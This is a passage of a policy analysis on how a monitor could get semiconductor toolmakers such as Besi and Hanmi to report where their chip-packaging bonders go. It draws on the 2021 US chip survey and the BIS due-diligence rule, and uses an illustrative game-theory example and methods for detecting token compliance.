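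A monitor could create some of that pressure by publishing the names of firms whose machines it finds in undeclared plants. Inspectors named the companies whose equipment they found in Iraq, according to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, which describes the decision as very controversial because the equipment had not been under export controls. A toolmaker that expected to be named even if it reported what it knew would have a reason to stay silent and hope that nobody found the machine. The monitor should therefore name only firms that failed to report what they knew.

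Large customers could also push toolmakers to report. Project Alpha's staff wanted big defence and aerospace companies to insist that their suppliers screen buyers properly. Nvidia could similarly ask its memory suppliers to buy bonders only from toolmakers that report, so a firm that did not report would lose orders. This would have little effect on a toolmaker that sells mainly to Chinese plants.

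A monitor could also offer toolmakers information in return. Leybold had trouble learning which buyers were fronts for weapons programmes, because much of what the German and American governments knew was classified. After it refused one Indian order, the same request arrived from a trading company in Bangkok and then from a firm in Moscow. A bonder maker that reported such an enquiry would benefit from hearing that two of its competitors had also received it.

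### The American request for chip data in 2021

During the chip shortage of 2021, the US Commerce Department asked chipmakers and their customers to fill in a voluntary questionnaire by 8 November. It covered stocks, backlogs, delivery times and each product's top customers, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Top Global Chipmakers Resist Biden Bid for Supply Chain Data* (2021). But the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that the government might use the Defense Production Act if companies did not answer, as The Japan Times (2021) reported. This Cold War law lets the government demand information from industry.

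Raimondo spent the two weeks before the deadline calling the heads of the major chip producers, and told Bloomberg that all of them had promised to comply. But their answers left out much of what she had asked for. TSMC gave no information about specific customers. Samsung said that, after consulting the Commerce Department, it had disclosed nothing about customers "due to contractual obligations". SK Hynix said it had sent what it could while keeping its clients' trust. More than 30 companies had answered by about the deadline but withheld details they considered sensitive (Zhu, 2021, *Companies respond to US chip survey but withhold key data*).

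The chipmakers had commercial reasons for this. A source quoted by eeNews Analog said that if all the requested information leaked, clients would find it very easy to choose between chipmakers. Taiwan's government said it would back its companies against "unreasonable requests", according to Reuters (2021), and South Korean firms negotiated with Washington over how much to send.

Raimondo's threat to compel answers persuaded nearly every major producer to respond, which a purely voluntary request might not have done. The Commerce Department later announced that typical chip buyers' stocks had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five days in 2021. Totals were enough to answer a question about the whole market, but Raimondo had also wanted to know where the chips were going and whether anyone was hoarding them, which is hard to determine without customers' names. She did not compel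 companies to provide the missing answers.

A monitor that used the same method could expect to learn roughly how many bonders each toolmaker had sold in China, but not the address of each one. The threat would also be less effective the second time, because toolmakers know that the government accepted partial answers from Samsung and TSMC.

The Commerce Department had an easier task with its Early Alert System, which tracked COVID-related shutdowns at chip plants around the world (U.S. Department of Commerce (2022)), because a company whose plant had closed might want the U.S. government's help in reopening it. A toolmaker gets no similar benefit from reporting that two bonders are missing.

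### What toolmakers gave the House Select Committee

In late 2024, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party asked five toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron, about their sales to China. The committee can issue subpoenas, so the firms had reason to answer. Its October 2025 report put their combined 2024 sales in China at about $38 billion.

The committee needed more than national totals to break down sales by type of customer, and ASML and Tokyo Electron supplied the data even though neither is American. Both have large American operations and need the US government's goodwill, which may have mattered more to them than the committee's formal powers. The data covered only sales, so it did not show where each machine was or whether it was running.

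The committee then used the figures to argue for tighter limits on the firms' Chinese sales, and within six months members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act. Toolmakers will remember this when someone next asks for their data. A monitor could reassure them by promising not to pass their figures to officials who set export controls, though an agreement that restricts equipment sales would make that promise hard to keep.

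### The due-diligence rule of January 2025

In 2024 TechInsights found silicon made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI processor. TSMC had apparently made it for another Chinese company without knowing that Huawei would get it. BIS responded in January 2025 with a rule that makes chipmakers and packaging firms check what their customers are buying.

Under the rule, a chipmaker must presume that any logic chip made with 16- or 14-nanometre technology or better is a restricted AI chip. It can overcome the presumption if BIS has approved the chip's designer, or if the chipmaker or an approved packaging firm confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, too few for a leading AI processor. BIS's first lists named about thirty designers and two dozen packaging firms. For some designers that BIS has not yet approved, the chipmaker must vet the customer and send BIS a report every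 quarter.

Chipmakers had to comply with the rule from 31 January 2025. In May 2025, BIS abandoned another rule from the same week, on the worldwide spread of AI chips, but kept this one. ChinaTalk describes American chip controls as essentially unchanged under the second Trump administration, so the rule was presumably still in force in 2026.

Most of the evidence of compliance concerns shipments. In February 2025 the trade press reported that TSMC had told Chinese designers it would withhold their advanced chips unless an approved firm had packaged them and certified the result. BIS does not publish the quarterly reports, so outsiders can't judge how accurate they are.

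The rule changed TSMC's behaviour quickly because TSMC could not ship the chips without the certificate. A company can put off a report that is due after a sale, but it has a strong reason to file promptly if the sale depends on the report. A monitoring scheme could do the same by forbidding a toolmaker to deliver a new bonder to a plant until the toolmaker had reported on the older ones there. This would work best for plants that are still expanding, and would have no effect on plants that had stopped buying bonders.

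The lists also reward packaging firms for cooperating, because a designer whose chips need a certificate will go to a firm that can issue one. Firms that can't vouch for their chips lose customers, whereas companies usually fear losing customers by reporting. Governments could publish a similar list of toolmakers that report properly and require chipmakers in member countries to buy from it.

### Compulsory surveys

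The Defense Production Act, which Raimondo did not use in 2021, lets BIS run compulsory surveys of American industry. A person who wilfully refuses to answer can face a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison. The fine would be trivial for Applied Materials, but the executive who decides whether to answer would not want to risk prison. BIS may not normally disclose answers that a company marks as confidential, and an official who leaks them faces the same maximum penalty. The government can override this protection if it finds that secrecy would harm national defence.

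In 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) surveyed American companies about where they got their older types of chips. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that December that about half of them did not know whether their products contained Chinese chips. A legal duty can make a company answer even when it doesn't have the information. A duty to report where bonders are should therefore come with a duty to record each machine's serial number and location at every service visit.

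The surveys' confidentiality rule would also be harder to apply to an international monitor. BIS keeps the answers within one government, which can prosecute officials who leak them. A toolmaker would trust a promise of secrecy much less if it came from a body with both American and Chinese staff.

### Why a firm may prefer an order

A toolmaker that is willing to report may still want its government to require it to, so that it can tell its customers it had no choice. For the same reason, companies often offer to help investigators but ask for a subpoena first. American lawyers call this a "friendly subpoena".

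Contracts are one reason to prefer a legal duty. Samsung cited its contracts when it withheld customers' names in 2021, but most confidentiality agreements allow disclosure that the law requires. Leybold was under no legal order when it refused in 1992 to start up a furnace it had sold to an Indian nuclear plant. A Leybold subsidiary told India that American authorities had "strongly advised" against the work, but admitted that those authorities had no jurisdiction over it. India accused Leybold of breaking its contract, and the company had to pay the plant a substantial penalty. With a binding order from the German government, Leybold would have had a better legal defence and could have blamed the government.

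Blame for a disclosure matters even when nobody sues. According to SemiWiki, Chinese state media called TSMC's answer to the 2021 questionnaire a "surrender", but took care to accuse the government in Taipei rather than TSMC. Although TSMC had formally volunteered its answer, Raimondo's public threats probably made it easier to treat the company as a victim.

An order would not protect Besi from China if China had not accepted the monitoring. A voluntary report might look even worse to China, because Besi could not say it had been forced to inform on its customers. An order protects a toolmaker best from customers in countries that have joined the agreement.

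The other reason to want an order is that it can bind rivals.

### Two bonder makers

Suppose Besi and Hanmi sell similar bonders to the same customers. Each decides whether to report, and the following invented figures show how much Besi's yearly profit would change, in millions of euros, compared with a year in which neither reports:

| | Hanmi reports | Hanmi stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Besi reports | +5 | −21 |
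| Besi stays silent | +15 | 0 |

If Besi and Hanmi both report, governments can see where the bonders are going and allow more sales, which is worth €8 million to each firm. Each spends €1 million on reporting and loses €2 million from customers who switch to Chinese machines, so each is €5 million better off. If only Besi reports, it gets no extra sales, because the monitor can see only half the market. It still spends €1 million on reporting, and it loses €20 million of profit from customers who leave, most of whom go to Hanmi. Hanmi gains €15 million. If only Hanmi reports, the same figures apply with the firms swapped.

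Without a law, Besi does better by staying silent whether or not Hanmi reports. Hanmi reasons the same way, so neither reports, although each would be €5 million better off if both did. They could promise each other to report, but each would then gain €10 million by breaking the promise.

Now suppose the Netherlands and South Korea both require reports, and a silent firm can expect to pay €12 million a year in fines, after allowing for the chance that nobody catches it:

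| | Hanmi reports | Hanmi stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Besi reports | +5 | −21 |
| Besi stays silent | +3 | −12 |

Besi now does better by matching Hanmi, whether Hanmi reports or stays silent. The law works only if each firm believes that the other will obey it. Besi would therefore care a great deal about how seriously South Korea enforced its law, so both governments should publish how many inspections they carry out and fines they impose.

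If South Korea exempts Hanmi, the arrangement fails. Hanmi pays no fines and gains more by staying silent, so Besi loses €21 million if it reports and €12 million if it pays the fines instead. Besi will pay the fines, or file reports that contain as little as possible. To get it to report fully, the Dutch government would have to raise the expected fine above €21 million or pay Besi more than €9 million a year. That fine is roughly double the one needed when both firms were bound and expected each other to comply, which was just over €10 million.

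An exempt third firm can also turn Besi and Hanmi against the law. Suppose both must report but ASMPT, in Singapore, need not. Some customers will move to ASMPT, so Besi and Hanmi will each lose more than €2 million of profit. The extra sales bring each firm €8 million and reporting costs €1 million, so both are better off with the law until that loss reaches €7 million. Each had €20 million at stake, so both will start lobbying against the law if ASMPT can take more than about a third of the threatened business.

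In practice, customers switch bonders less freely than this, and toolmakers know these figures less precisely. But the example shows why a toolmaker might support a law that also binds its competitors and oppose one that binds only itself. American toolmakers' complaints about ASML and Tokyo Electron after 2022 follow the same logic.

International law is likely to leave some companies exempt. Masters points out in *Nuclear Proliferation* that nuclear treaties and Security Council resolutions place duties on states, which must then pass their own laws to bind companies. If a state is unwilling or unable to pass those laws, its companies are not bound. Under an agreement on packaging tools, reporting should therefore start everywhere on the same day, and only after the governments of all the main toolmakers have passed their laws. Waiting for the slowest country would delay the scheme, but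 starting without South Korea or Singapore would give toolmakers elsewhere a reason to resist from the start.

A legal duty also has limits when it binds every firm. Hobbs and Young argue that punishment alone is likely to achieve "mere compliance" at best. The duty should therefore cover facts that a monitor can check, such as serial numbers and addresses. Engineers' suspicions should go through a voluntary channel that can withhold the firm's name.

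### How token compliance shows

A toolmaker that resents the duty can obey it on paper. It could hand repairs over to a local agent who has no duty to report, sell through a new subsidiary in a country outside the agreement, or bury the monitor in reports with nothing useful in them. All of these can also have innocent explanations:

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Service visits fall but parts sales don't | The customer now does its own repairs | Ask who receives the parts and who fits them |
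| A new subsidiary sells bonders from a third country | The firm is following customers who have moved there | Compare deliveries with the country's packaging plants |
| Reports multiply but few prove useful | Staff are nervous about missing something | Test whether the firm can tell odd requests from ordinary ones |

Suppose Besi's engineers used to make 72 visits a year to the plant with twelve bonders. A year after reporting begins they make ten, but the plant orders almost as many spare parts as before, so someone else is repairing the machines. An auditor could discover this by reading the parts records at Besi's office, without sending the customer's orders to the monitor. The law should then apply to the machine, whoever employs the person repairing it. Any agent who gets parts, manuals or passwords from Besi would have to record the same facts as Besi's own engineers, and Besi would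 have to name its agents.

This would be hard to enforce in a country that had not joined the agreement, and it would miss plants that bought unauthorised parts.

Subsidiaries are easier to check because the machines still have to come from a factory. If Besi's factories built 500 bonders in a year and its reports account for 460 sold and 20 in stock, the monitor should ask about the other 20. Gaps in the serial numbers would show which ones they were. The parent company should also have a legal duty to report sales by the whole group, or firms will look for the most convenient place to register a subsidiary. Masters notes that at least one supplier to Pakistan's nuclear programme seems to have been set up in a favourable jurisdiction for that purpose.

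The monitor could test whether a toolmaker is screening its enquiries by sending it fake ones. It might send ten suspicious requests a year, each from an invented trading company that won't say where the bonder is going. A firm that reports 80% of such requests would have a 99% chance of reporting at least five of the ten, compared with about 3% for a firm that reports only 20%. The monitor should also send ten ordinary requests, because a firm that reports everything would pass the first test. If the firm flags the ordinary requests as often as the suspicious ones, its reports don't help the monitor tell them apart.

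These tests cover the sales office but not the engineers. To test the engineers, the monitor can compare different toolmakers' reports, since a plant that stacks memory needs both grinders and bonders. Suppose Disco reports grinders at 40 plants and Besi reports bonders at 30, with 24 plants on both lists. Besi has reported 60% of the plants on Disco's list. If Besi has reported the same share of all plants, there are about 50 (30 divided by 0.6). The two lists together contain 46, so about four plants are missing from both.

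This method, which biologists use to count fish in a lake, could underestimate the number of missing plants, because a plant that wants to stay hidden will avoid both toolmakers. Some plants also buy their bonders from Hanmi instead of Besi, which would make Besi's reporting look less thorough than it is. The comparison is more useful over time. If the share of Disco's plants on Besi's list falls from 60% to 35%, the monitor should find out whether Besi has lost customers or stopped reporting them.

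Comparing records will not reveal unwritten instructions, such as a manager telling engineers not to look into neighbouring rooms. Many of the engineers who hear such instructions would be in China, where reporting them could be dangerous, but compliance staff at head office may hear of them too. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective ways of checking an AI agreement. The monitor should interview toolmakers' compliance staff without their managers present, and the law should protect the staff from dismissal for what they say.
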